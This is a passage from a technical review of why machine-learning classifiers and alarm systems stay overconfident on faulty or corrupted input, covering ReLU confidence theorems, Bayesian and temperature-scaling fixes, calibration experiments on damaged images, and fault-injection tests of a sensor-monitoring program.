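The theorem does not apply to radial basis function networks, which Hein and colleagues also analysed. These networks compute each score as a sum of bumps centred on the training examples. The bumps fade with distance, so all the scores approach zero far from the training data and the classes become equally probable.

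### Ways to lower the confidence

Hein and colleagues propose training the network on noise images as well as real ones, with a penalty for confidence on the noise. In the stronger version, the training program searches for the nearby variant of each noise image that produces the highest confidence, and penalises that one. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, this reduced mean confidence on noise from 82.5% to 10%, the lowest possible value with ten classes. The error rate on ordinary photographs did not rise. But mean confidence was still 76.4% on photographs from a related collection, with classes the network had not learned.

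This training doesn't guarantee low confidence far from the data, because the retrained network is still a ReLU network and the theorem still applies to it. The median factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, replied with a guarantee for two-class networks. Their method treats the network's weights as uncertain, with a Gaussian distribution around the trained values, and averages the predictions over that distribution. If the log-odds then have mean $m$ and variance $v$, the averaged probability is approximately

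$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right).$$

Far from the data, the mean and the standard deviation both grow in proportion to distance, so their ratio settles at a finite value and the confidence stays below a limit that is less than 1. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that uncertainty in the last layer's weights is enough to produce this limit, so the method can be added to a trained network with little computation.

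The limit may still be high. Suppose the slope in the one-sensor example is uncertain, with a mean of 2, and the boundary stays at 2. The table shows the probability of an event under the approximation.

| Standard deviation of the slope | Probability at a reading of 10 | Limit at very large readings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| 0.5 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| 0.1 | 0.9999994 | indistinguishable from 1 |

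More training data usually reduces uncertainty about the weights, which moves a model down this table. Li and colleagues tested a last-layer method of this kind on three image classes and found that its ability to detect unfamiliar images approached that of an ordinary network as the training set grew.

In Kristiadi and colleagues' experiments on four two-class image tasks, their method lowered mean confidence on greatly magnified noise from about 99% or more to 51–68%, but it also lowered mean confidence on ordinary test images from 94–100% to 67–81%. The proof covers only two classes, and on ten-class handwritten digits the last-layer version remained 99.9% confident on magnified noise.

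Later the same year, the three authors strengthened the guarantee in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020). They added a source of uncertainty whose variance grows with the cube of the distance from the data instead of the square. The uncertainty then outgrows the mean, so all classes become equally probable far from the data, however many there are.

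Other methods model unfamiliar input explicitly. In *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, Meinke and Hein (2019) estimate one density for familiar inputs and a wider one for everything else. Where the wider density is much larger, their classifier gives each of its $M$ classes a probability close to $1/M$. They prove how far an input must be from the training data for this to happen. In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023) add an extra class whose score uses the squares of the network's internal values, so that it eventually exceeds the ordinary scores as inputs move away from the training data.

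A simple version for the one-sensor example would give "no event" a score of 0, "event" a score of $2x-4$ and "unfamiliar" a score of $0.4x^2-8$. The "unfamiliar" score is the highest for readings above about 6.5, so a sensor stuck at 10 is no longer classified as "event". A sensor stuck at 0 is still classified as "no event", because 0 is a familiar reading.

Rashid and colleagues also note that layer normalisation, a common network component, prevents confidence from getting arbitrarily close to 1. It rescales the values within a layer separately for each input, which keeps the scores bounded. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves a similar bound on the outputs of infinitely wide networks. In the paper's experiments on small networks, the outputs levelled off outside the training range. But a bounded score can still be large, and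 a log-odds cap of 16 would allow a probability as high as the stuck sensor's.

Lower confidence doesn't necessarily prevent a false alarm either. In the earlier tank example, where a miss is as bad as 38 false alarms, an alert needs only a 2.6% probability of an event. A two-class system that correctly lowered its confidence to 50% on broken input would still send an alert, unless it had a third output that referred such input to a person.

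### Bounded inputs, clipping and scaling

Real sensors have a maximum reading, so no input can be scaled up indefinitely. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. The theorem describes a tendency that a particular fault may or may not trigger.

Some experiments show the opposite tendency. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested image and text networks on eight datasets with increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as noisy or rotated pictures. The predictions tended to move towards the best constant answer, meaning the best single answer to give without any information about the input. This probably happened because unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's built-in constants dominated the output. The paper also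 reports exceptions and does not fully explain when the pattern holds.

For a classifier with ten equally common classes, the best constant answer is 10% for each, which is suitably cautious. But an alerting system may have learned from data in which only 1% of periods contained an event. Its best constant answer is then a 1% probability of an event, or 99% confidence that there is none. Falling back on that answer when the input is degraded prevents false alarms, but it could also hide real events.

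Clipping replaces any value outside a permitted range with the nearest permitted one. If the one-sensor system clips readings to its training range, a sensor stuck at 10 appears as 4. The probability of an event drops from 0.9999999 to 0.98, which would still trigger most alerts. Clipping also removes the best evidence of the fault by replacing an impossible reading with an ordinary one. The system should therefore record when it clips a reading.

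Hein and colleagues clipped every pixel in their magnified noise images to between 0 and 1. Ordinary networks were still more than 95% confident on 98.7% to 99.9% of the images. Magnifying uniform noise by a factor of 8 and then clipping it leaves about seven in eight pixels at the maximum, like readings from a bank of saturated sensors. Each value is valid, but the combination is unlike anything in the training data. The networks retrained on noise did better, though one was still overconfident on half the images.

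An extreme reading stays extreme when it is scaled with constants from the training data, but some systems scale each recording by its own mean and spread, which removes differences in size. *CUORE Data Release for ML Applications* (2026), which describes pulses recorded by a particle-physics detector, provides an offset and a scale for each pulse so that researchers can compare shapes. After scaling, two pulses of the same shape look alike even if one was much taller. The dataset keeps the original values and the constants, so users can recover the height.

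Scaling can hide a failing sensor in the same way. *Cross-Sensor RGB Spectrograms* (2026), a paper on displaying data from three magnetometers, explains that a sensor that has lost sensitivity looks the same as the others if the software scales each channel separately to between 0 and 1. Scaling the three together would make the weak channel darker. The paper recommends producing both views.

Noise shrinks a real signal's scaled value, because the system divides by the spread and noise increases the spread. Suppose a brain-wave recording normally has a standard deviation of 30 microvolts, and a seizure produces a wave of 90 microvolts, or 3 in scaled units. If a loose electrode adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 60 microvolts, the total standard deviation rises to 67 and the same wave scales to 1.3. With these scaled values, the one-sensor formula's probability of an event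 would fall from 88% to 21%.

Mohammadi and Zarei (2026), in *RobustSeiz*, found this kind of failure in a seizure detector that scales each channel by its own spread. Simulated noise from poor electrode contact cut the share of seizures it detected from 57% to 6%. They also measured certainty by running the network several times with some of its units randomly switched off and checking how closely the results agreed. Agreement rose as the noise made the detector miss more seizures. Only a quarter of all the failures in their tests came with a drop in certainty.

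### Filled gaps

Filled gaps escape notice because the usual substitutes for a missing reading, the channel's mean and its last valid reading, are ordinary values.

In the one-sensor example, the mean of the quiet readings is about 0.9. If the link fails and the system fills the gap with that mean, the estimated probability of an event is about 10%, whatever the water is doing. If the system instead repeats the last reading, it can miss an event or prolong a false alert. A last reading of 0.5 keeps the probability at 5% even if the tank overflows. If the last reading was 3.5, perhaps from a brief splash, the probability stays at 95% and the alert continues until the link returns.

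The classifier's probability leaves out the uncertainty about the missing value. Suppose the level was equally likely to stay at 0.5 or rise to 3.5 after the link failed. Averaging the classifier's output over both possibilities, which statisticians call multiple imputation, gives a 50% probability of an event, compared with 5% if the system repeats 0.5, which is single imputation. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) recommends including the uncertainty of filled values when explaining a model's predictions, and the same reasoning applies to the model's confidence.

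Multiple imputation still depends on a good model of what the missing values might have been. If a flood cuts the cable, readings go missing because the water is high, and a model built from ordinary gaps will mostly produce low values. Statisticians call such data missing not at random. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) therefore tests the calibration and accuracy of imputation methods, and includes different patterns of missing data.

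### Why a clean false-alarm rate does not carry over

Developers can choose a threshold by counting alerts on event-free recordings. This works even if the classifier's probabilities are badly calibrated, but it ties the false-alarm rate to the distribution of readings in those recordings.

In the one-sensor example, a 5% false-alarm rate requires a threshold at a reading of about 2.7. The following table shows what happens if the threshold stays there while the sensor changes.

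| State of the sensor | False-alarm rate | Events caught |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 5% | 74% |
| Reads 1 unit too high | 17% | 92% |
| Passes on half of each reading | 0% | 0% |
| Stuck at 10 | 100% | 100% |
| Stuck at 0 | 0% | 0% |

In general, the only limit on how much the false-alarm rate can change is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of quiet readings. This limit is useful when the shift is small, but for a sensor stuck at 10 the distance is 1, so the false-alarm rate can take any value from 0% to 100%.

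The input can change without a fault. Mohammadi and Zarei trained a small seizure detector on recordings from one hospital and chose its threshold using held-back patients from the same collection. On a separate paediatric collection with no added noise, the detector caught 76% of seizures but raised 74 false alarms a day.

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that derive error guarantees from a set of calibration examples. In their standard form, these guarantees also require new data to come from the same distribution as the calibration data. *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to inputs with missing values by filling gaps in the calibration data with random draws from a suitable distribution. It requires the missing values to be marked, so it doesn't protect against a stuck gauge.

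## Experiments on classifiers given corrupted images

Theory shows that a classifier can be confident on corrupted input, but not how often ordinary damage causes this. Researchers have measured it mostly with image classifiers, because a photograph can be blurred or darkened without changing its correct label. In these experiments, confidence usually falls as images get worse, but more slowly than accuracy. The gap depends on the network, its training and the damage, and recent findings seem to conflict on whether newer networks have the problem at all.

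Many of the studies use ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by adding distortions such as blur, fog, snow, pixelation and compression to ImageNet's test images at five levels of severity. A camera that watches for smoke or intruders could produce similar images in bad weather or over a slow link.

### Recalibration on clean images

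In the mid-2000s, neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that the larger networks of the following decade were not well calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, an old five-layer network had an expected calibration error of 0.049. A 110-layer network was more accurate but had an expected calibration error of 0.165, because its confidence was well above its accuracy.

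Guo and colleagues' explanation is that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, further training can still improve its score by pushing its confidence towards 100%. In one of their runs, this late phase of training lowered the network's error rate on test images from 29% to 27% but made its probabilities less accurate.

Their remedy was temperature scaling, which divides every class score by the same number $T$ before the softmax:

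$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

With scores of 4, 1 and 0, the top class has a probability of 94% at $T=1$ and 74% at $T=2$. Developers choose the $T$ that best fits the known answers on held-back images. Changing $T$ doesn't change the top class, so accuracy stays the same. The 110-layer network's ECE fell from 0.165 to 0.013, and the ECEs of two ImageNet networks fell from about 0.06 to 0.02. Guo and colleagues state that, for this to work, the held-back images must come from the same distribution as the images the network will receive in use.

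Even when that condition holds, temperature scaling does less for an alarm than these figures suggest. In a yes-or-no classifier, dividing the log-odds by $T$ changes the probabilities but keeps the inputs in the same order. If developers then reset the threshold to give the same false-alarm rate on clean recordings, the same inputs trigger alerts as before. If they keep the threshold fixed, such as at the 2.6% in the tank example, a temperature above 1 produces more alerts because it raises every probability below 50%.

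### Eighty distortions

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested whether models calibrated on clean data stay calibrated on corrupted data. They applied 16 types of distortion at five intensities to ImageNet and to CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small photographs. They compared an unmodified network with several methods for improving its probabilities, including temperature scaling with $T$ chosen on clean images, dropout, and ensembles. Dropout runs the network many times with random units switched off and averages the answers. The ensemble averages the answers of ten networks trained separately from different random starting points.

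They also tested predictions of whether someone would click on an online advertisement. About a quarter of the examples were clicks. They damaged the data by replacing some input values with random ones, much as a data-path fault might. The table gives the median ECE over the damaged versions of each dataset, with the upper quartile in brackets.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Advertisement clicks |
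|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 (0.288) | 0.102 (0.164) | 0.097 (0.135) |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 (0.180) | 0.072 (0.129) | 0.113 (0.149) |
| Dropout | 0.034 (0.174) | 0.043 (0.109) | 0.085 (0.116) |
| Ensemble | 0.037 (0.110) | 0.032 (0.053) | 0.100 (0.141) |

Temperature scaling still helped on corrupted images, but its expected calibration error (ECE) rose sharply as the corruption became more severe. Ensembles were the most robust, and an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit. A single network with twice as many filters did no better than the original, so the ensembles' advantage did not come from size alone.

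On the advertisement task, the one most like an alarm, temperature scaling worsened calibration. The ensemble barely changed the expected calibration error, although it was the best at ranking clicks above non-clicks at most levels of damage. Results from photographs therefore may not carry over to other kinds of input.

Ovadia and colleagues also tested a method that treats only the last layer's weights as uncertain. On damaged ImageNet photographs, its median ECE was 0.106, slightly worse than the unmodified network's 0.102. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that a method of the same general type limits confidence far from the training data, but distorted photographs may not be far enough away for that limit to matter.

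### Newer networks on damaged photographs

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested 180 models from 16 families and found that the trend Guo and colleagues reported had not continued. Vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, two recent families, were accurate and well calibrated on clean photographs, and their calibration worsened more slowly than other families' on ImageNet-C. Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on clean images but better calibrated on badly damaged ones.

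They also found that the choice of bins can reverse a comparison between models. In one family of networks, the more accurate models had higher ECE than the less accurate ones with some numbers of bins and lower ECE with others, because random variation in small bins inflates the ECE of less accurate models more.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three newer architectures (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones (ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer). They used 95 distorted versions of ImageNet (19 distortions at five severities each) and two sets of real photographs. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs collected by ImageNet's original procedure, and ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them.

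The newer networks were underconfident on clean images. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, which puts its mean confidence at about 77%. As the distortions grew more severe, ECE rose for the older networks and fell for the newer ones. The same split appeared on ImageNet-V2, where ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older networks and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer ones. ImageNet-A is a less fair comparison, because it consists of images that a ResNet-50 misclassified and one of the older networks was a ResNet-50.

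Hekler and colleagues explain the improvement as two errors cancelling. Damage raises confidence relative to accuracy in every network, so a network that starts out underconfident becomes better calibrated before it becomes overconfident. Suppose damage cuts the accuracy of a network like ConvNeXt from 86% to 60% and its confidence from 77% to 62%. Its confidence was 9 points too low and is now 2 points too high, so its ECE improves even though it makes many more mistakes.

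This also explains why recalibration can backfire. If developers first raise the network's confidence on clean images to 86%, and the same damage again lowers it by 15 points, the network ends at 71% confidence with 60% accuracy. EVA followed this pattern. At the two highest severities, every recalibration method tested raised its ECE, with temperature scaling adding 0.018 and 0.034. An operator who relied on the recalibrated model's good calibration on clean images would have been better off without the recalibration.

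### Satellite images under cloud

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, a different paper from the imputation study of the same name, found a much more general failure. They tested 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for another program to use. Eight were trained on satellite or aerial images, seven were trained on ordinary photographs, and one used random filters as a baseline. They left each encoder unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output, as many users of such models do. The classifier had to assign each image to one of 10 to 45 classes, such as types of land use.

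They then added cloud and shadow, sensor noise or motion blur at five severities. On clean images, the average accuracy was 0.84, and the average ECE was 0.034 for the satellite encoders and 0.038 for the photograph encoders. The next table shows the results at the middle and highest severities.

| Damage | Severity | Accuracy, all encoders | ECE, satellite encoders | ECE, photograph encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
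| Cloud | 3 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Cloud | 5 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Sensor noise | 3 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Sensor noise | 5 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Motion blur | 3 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Motion blur | 5 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

Almost every encoder became overconfident. Under the heaviest cloud, the 16 encoders had an average expected calibration error of about 0.50 and an accuracy of 15%, which implies a mean confidence of at most about 65%. Cloud covers the whole image at that level, so confidence should have been close to chance.

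Calibration on clean images barely predicted which encoder would cope best. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are the same and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.07 between the ranking by ECE on clean images and the ranking under medium cloud. By contrast, Minderer and colleagues had compared families of networks on photographs and found that the best models on clean images generally stayed the best on altered ones. A buyer choosing an image classifier for an alarm would therefore need results on the type of image and damage expected in use.

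To look for a cause, Lehmann and colleagues measured how much image damage changed the encoders' outputs. It changed the output of satellite encoders less than that of photograph encoders, although both lost similar amounts of accuracy. If an encoder's output hardly changes, the confidence of the classifier that uses it is unlikely to fall much. On average, 14% of the satellite encoders' answers were wrong and more than 90% confident even though the damage had shifted the encoder's output by more than the median amount, compared with 6% for photograph encoders. These are correlations, and Panopticon, a satellite encoder whose output changed little under damage, had the fewest such errors of all.

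The usual corrections did not solve the problem. Under medium cloud, temperature scaling changed the satellite encoders' average ECE from 0.400 to 0.403. Ensembles of five classifiers helped some encoders substantially but others hardly at all. For one encoder, they helped at medium severity but made results worse at the highest severity. A Gaussian-process classifier, which represents its uncertainty explicitly, roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

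The ensemble's result in the satellite tests may be weaker partly because its five classifiers all received the same encoder's output and so shared its errors. Ovadia and colleagues trained every network in an ensemble separately.

### Why the results differ

Both studies found that image damage raises confidence relative to accuracy. The networks differed in their initial confidence and in how much accuracy they lost. Hekler and colleagues' newer networks began several points underconfident. Lehmann and colleagues' encoders mostly began close to calibrated, and severe cloud and noise cut their accuracy by about 70 points. After such a loss, even a network that began 9 points underconfident would have become overconfident unless its confidence had also fallen sharply.

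One of the satellite tests shows both patterns. Of the 16 encoders, Swin-Tiny had the highest ECE on clean images (0.064) but by far the lowest under medium cloud (0.09). Temperature scaling then raised its ECE by 0.069. Initial underconfidence would produce this pattern, as it did with EVA.

The type of damage also matters. Hekler and colleagues average over 19 distortions, which can hide a few very harmful ones. In the satellite tests, 13 of the 16 encoders still had an ECE below 0.2 under medium motion blur, but seven exceeded 0.6 under medium sensor noise. "Severity 3" doesn't refer to the same physical amount of damage in each test, so images with the same grade in different studies aren't necessarily equally difficult.

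Architecture alone cannot explain the difference. ConvNeXt was the most robust network in Hekler and colleagues' tests, but in the satellite study, the expected calibration error of a larger ConvNeXt encoder with different training rose from 0.048 on clean images to 0.26 under medium cloud and 0.52 under the heaviest cloud.

The choice of data seems to matter more than the architecture. Hekler and colleagues also retrained ConvNeXt, BEiT and two older networks to classify about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions, then corrupted the test images. This time ECE rose along with the error rate in all four networks. They conclude that the earlier robustness of ConvNeXt and BEiT came from training, particularly on huge numbers of images similar to the test images, and not from the architecture.

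But training on similar images cannot be enough to prevent overconfidence. The satellite encoders had learned from satellite images, yet on average they were more overconfident than the photograph encoders in all 15 combinations of damage and severity. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the way developers vary the training images could explain this. Training on ordinary photographs often includes deliberately blurred and recoloured copies, while many satellite encoders are trained mostly on cropped, flipped or partly masked ones. Neither study varied one of these factors while holding the others fixed.

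Leaving the encoders unchanged is another possible cause, but calibration can worsen without it. Hekler and colleagues adjusted the whole network for the skin images, and damage to the images still worsened its calibration. How the satellite encoders would behave after full retraining is unknown.

### Refusing the least confident answers

If confidence falls on bad images, a system can withhold its least confident answers and pass those cases to a person. On clean photographs, Minderer and colleagues found that accuracy mattered more for this than calibration. They compared two networks, one with an error rate 8 percentage points lower and the other with an expected calibration error 0.009 lower. The more accurate network had the lower total penalty for errors and withheld answers as long as it withheld no more than 70% of its answers.

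Lehmann and colleagues withheld the least confident 10% of classifiers' answers and measured the accuracy of the rest. On images corrupted by cloud and noise, the gain in accuracy shrank to zero as the corruption became more severe. For a few encoders, the remaining answers were slightly less accurate than the full set.

Some of this decline is arithmetic. Even if every withheld answer is wrong, withholding 10% of answers can raise accuracy by at most 9.3 points from a starting accuracy of 0.84, and by at most 1.7 points from 0.15. At that withholding rate, no confidence measure could have produced a large gain under the heaviest cloud.

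Their other measure takes the error rate among the answers given, averages it over every possible refusal rate, and subtracts the value for a perfect ordering, in which the system withholds all its wrong answers first, so a perfect ordering scores zero. The average score was 0.038 on clean images, 0.187 under medium cloud and 0.201 under the heaviest. If accuracy is $a$, a random ordering scores about $-a \ln a$, or roughly 0.15, 0.37 and 0.28 for these three conditions. By this rough comparison, confidence was still well above chance at separating right answers from wrong ones under medium cloud, but kept only a little of that ability under the heaviest.

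A live system has a harder task because it cannot sort a whole batch of damaged images by confidence before deciding which answers to withhold. It needs a fixed confidence cut-off, usually chosen on clean data. When many wrong answers have high confidence, they pass this cut-off.

### Stated and internal confidence

Confidence can be measured in two ways in vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. A user can ask the model how sure it is, or a program can read the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, compared the two in Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, both with about two billion parameters. Each model chose from four names for the dish in each of 100 photographs. The photographs were clean or had one of six kinds of damage typical of phone cameras, at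 three severities.

Qwen2-VL's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. SmolVLM produced a usable confidence figure in only one of five pilot attempts, so the comparison uses only Qwen2-VL.

Ferdous measured how well stated and internal confidence detect errors, using the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. On clean photographs, stated confidence scored 0.49 and internal confidence 0.92, but Qwen2-VL gave only one wrong answer there. The photographs with the greatest loss of resolution are more informative because the model made eight errors on them. On these, stated confidence scored 0.50 and internal confidence 0.95, and the margins of error did not overlap.

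Neither stated nor internal confidence worked in the worst conditions. When Ferdous cut the brightness to 15% and added noise, Qwen2-VL's accuracy dropped from 0.99 to 0.22, slightly below the 0.25 expected from guessing. Its stated confidence fell by only 0.03 and its internal confidence by 0.06. Internal confidence then scored 0.62 at detecting errors, with a margin of error that included chance. SmolVLM's accuracy fell to 0.42, and its internal confidence scored 0.54. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the model answers.

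Temperature scaling backfired here as it did with EVA. On clean photographs, confidence of about 0.90 was too low for an accuracy of 0.99, so the best temperature was 0.5, which raises confidence. This cut the ECE on clean photographs from 0.090 to 0.002. In severe low light, it raised confidence from 0.87 to about 0.98 and the ECE from 0.65 to 0.76.

The experiment used one set of food photographs, and asking the models for their confidence in a different way might have produced more varied figures. Both models are also far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, and Ferdous did not test whether the gap between stated and internal confidence narrows in larger models.

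### Damaged images and unfamiliar ones

An image can also be clear but show something absent from the training data. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) compared this situation with image corruption. They trained networks to recognise broad categories, such as "dog", from some subtypes and tested them on other subtypes of the same categories. A smoke detector has a similar problem when it is exposed to smoke from a material that was not in its training recordings.

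On 25 ImageNet categories, a ResNet-50 was 91% accurate on familiar subtypes and 61% accurate on new ones, while its mean confidence fell only from 93% to 82%. To make a fair comparison with image corruption, Su and colleagues distorted the familiar images and estimated how severe each type of distortion had to be to reduce accuracy as much as the new subtypes did. Averaged over four datasets, distortions of that severity lowered confidence by 17.3 points, while the new subtypes lowered it by 9.9.

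The networks' confidence fell more on damaged images than on new subtypes, but still less than their accuracy did. These networks were trained from scratch on each dataset. With an encoder pretrained on ImageNet, the two effects were closer in size, and the networks were less overconfident on new subtypes, though still somewhat overconfident.

More varied training data improved calibration on new subtypes. Overconfidence was greatest in categories with few subtypes in training, while predictions for dogs, which had 117 subtypes, stayed well calibrated. In a separate test, Su and colleagues raised the number of subtypes per category from one to four while keeping the number of images per category fixed, and the rise in ECE on new subtypes shrank from 31 points to 23. For an alarm, this suggests that recordings of many kinds of disturbance may help more than extra recordings of the same few.

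### From image tests to alarms

None of the image studies above reports how many false alarms and misses an event detector produces as damage grows and its threshold stays fixed. Two of their results come close. Su and colleagues set a confidence cut-off that flagged 5% of images from familiar subtypes as possibly new, but it caught only 6% to 16% of images from new subtypes, depending on the dataset. Ovadia and colleagues mixed DNA sequences from ten known groups of bacteria with sequences from 60 unknown ones. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers with at least 90% confidence were correct. Mohammadi and Zarei's seizure tests on brain-wave recordings are closer to testing an alarm because they count detected seizures and false alarms per day.

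Accuracy and ECE cannot supply the missing counts, because neither distinguishes false alarms from misses. Suppose two smoke detectors with dirty lenses are tested on 500 images with smoke and 500 without. Both are right 80% of the time and always 95% confident, so both have an ECE of 0.15. All of detector A's errors are misses, and all of detector B's are false alarms. If one image in 1,000 showed smoke in service, A would miss 40% of the images with smoke and never raise a false alarm. B would detect smoke every time but would also raise an alarm for 40% of the images without it, so only about one in 400 of its alarms would be real.

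Most of the tests also use many classes, often with roughly equal numbers of images in each, and record only the confidence in the top answer. An alarm usually has two classes of very unequal size, and its threshold may be far below 50%. A small rise in the estimated probability of an event can then trigger an alert without changing the top answer or greatly affecting the recorded confidence.

Finally, most of the image damage in these experiments is simulated. Lehmann and colleagues cite a benchmark of real changes in location, sensor and date, on which satellite models typically lost 15% to 20% of their performance, far less than they lost under the heaviest simulated cloud. Tests on individual images also leave out faults that exist only in a sequence, such as software repeating a camera's last frame after its link fails.

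## Experiments that inject faults into sensor streams

Researchers test how systems handle faults that unfold over time, such as slow drift or replayed readings, by adding them to a healthy sensor stream, recorded or simulated. They then count false alarms and misses, and sometimes check whether the system identifies the right cause. Dead links and frozen sensors are usually easy to identify, but slow drift is often mistaken for a real event.

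### Three causes and thirteen kinds of event

Klymenko tested the monitoring program described earlier on two simulated plants, a tank with a pump and a heated vessel. The 100 test runs lasted 20,000 seconds each and contained 2,942 injected events, some of which were real changes in the process and the rest faults in the instrument or the data path. The table gives severities in units of the gauge's normal noise, σ, which is 0.5 cm in the tank. The last two columns show how often the program was right when it named each cause, first with the level reading alone and then with a second channel.

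| True cause | Injected events | Detected | Right, one channel | Right, two channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process change | Shifts of 4–10σ, ramps of 0.02–0.08σ a second, changes of regime | 89.2% | 75.4% | 97.3% |
| Instrument fault | Bias steps and drifts of the same sizes, noise 2.5–5 times normal, stuck readings, saturation | 97.5% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Data-path fault | Spikes of 6–15σ, three-reading bursts, replays, zeros, dropouts | 99.3% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

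Overall, the program detected 96.3% of the events and raised 0.22 false alarms an hour. It missed real process changes more often than faults. No detector responded to 61 of the events (46 real changes and 15 drifts). Another 47 events began while the program was still evaluating an earlier trigger, and each of these counts as both a miss and a false alarm.

The program's main failure in naming causes was with drift. With one channel, it detected 207 drifts but attributed only 2 to the instrument. It called 176 of them real process changes, left 28 undetermined and attributed 1 to the data path. If operators received an alert for every process change the program reported, 85% of the detected drifts would cause false alarms.

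The injected drifts had the same slopes and durations as the real ramps. In the tank, even the steepest drift changed the reading by only 0.04 cm per second, about half the fastest change the pump can produce. Checking readings against that physical limit therefore could not detect the drifts, and without such a check a drift looks the same as a real ramp.

The program called most of these drifts process changes because of a default in its rules. If a level change is slow enough to be real and then settles, the program attributes it to the process. If the level is still moving after 240 seconds, it returns "undetermined". Reversing the default would only shift the errors to real ramps. Klymenko writes that any method that confidently names a cause in this situation is guessing, and that this includes the program's 176 verdicts.

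Sudden bias steps are easier to recognise because they can be faster than any real change. The program attributed at least 97% of detected steps of 5σ or more to the instrument, but only 24% of those at 2σ in the tank and 12% in the vessel. Without the speed test, the share of bias steps attributed to the instrument in the main benchmark fell from 99% to zero.

### What a second channel adds

Klymenko then added a channel that measures how fast the level is changing and does not share the gauge's faults. With this channel, the program attributed 198 of 213 detected drifts, or 93%, to the instrument.

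The program uses the new channel to keep its own estimate of the level:

$$\check{x}_t = 0.995\,(\check{x}_{t-1} + r_t) + 0.005\,\tilde{y}_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the measured rate and $\tilde{y}_t$ is the gauge reading after the removal of outliers. When only the gauge drifts, the estimate lags behind it. The program blames the instrument if the typical gap over the last 15 readings exceeds 2.5σ.

The small weight on the gauge reading keeps errors in the rate channel from accumulating forever, but it also makes the estimate slowly follow a faulty gauge. If the gauge drifts by $\beta$ a second, the gap between the gauge and the estimate levels off at about $199\beta$. A drift of 0.08σ a second passes the 2.5σ limit in about 35 seconds, while a drift of 0.02σ a second takes more than three minutes. Some of the slower injected drifts ended before the gap reached the limit, which may explain some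 of the 15 that the program still got wrong.

A drift slower than about 0.0126σ a second, or about 23 cm an hour in the tank, never reaches the limit. Klymenko's proof that a rate channel can expose any steady drift assumes that the software adds up the rate readings indefinitely, so it doesn't apply to this filter.

The simulated rate channel was also very good, with a twentieth of the gauge's noise and no failures. A power fault that disturbed both instruments could remove much of the benefit.

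### From simulated streams to recorded ones

Klymenko repeated the one-channel test on recordings from the Skoltech Anomaly Benchmark, a dataset from eight sensors on a water-circulation rig. In one version, Klymenko injected the same kinds of event into a recording of normal operation. In the other, the program monitored recordings of experiments in which the rig's operators caused real disturbances with valves and pumps.

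| Test data | Events | Detected | Cause correct | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated plants | 2,942 | 96.3% | 91.2% | 0.22 |
| Events injected into recordings | 2,040 | 80.8% | 84.5% | 3.6 |
| Real disturbances | 33 | 97% | no labels | 46 |

The real background signal sometimes changed faster than Klymenko's limit for plausible changes, so the program attributed 24 of the 112 injected level shifts it detected to the instrument. Two of the eight channels were too coarse for the exact-repeat checks, so the program detected only 62.5% of stuck readings across all channels, compared with 99.6% in simulation.

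The 46 false alarms an hour may overstate the problem. The program attributed 80 of the 92 false alarms behind that figure to the process, and Klymenko describes these as level changes that the dataset doesn't label. A simple comparison with the average of the last 300 readings detected all 33 disturbances with 11 false alarms an hour, although its median delay was 35 seconds, compared with the program's 15. Klymenko concludes that the program alarms too often on real data for unattended use.

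Even the low false alarm rate in simulation looks good only because events were frequent. The simulated runs contained an event about every 11 minutes, so more than 97% of detections matched one. If events came once a day, 0.22 false alarms an hour would mean about five false alarms per event, and precision would be about 16%.

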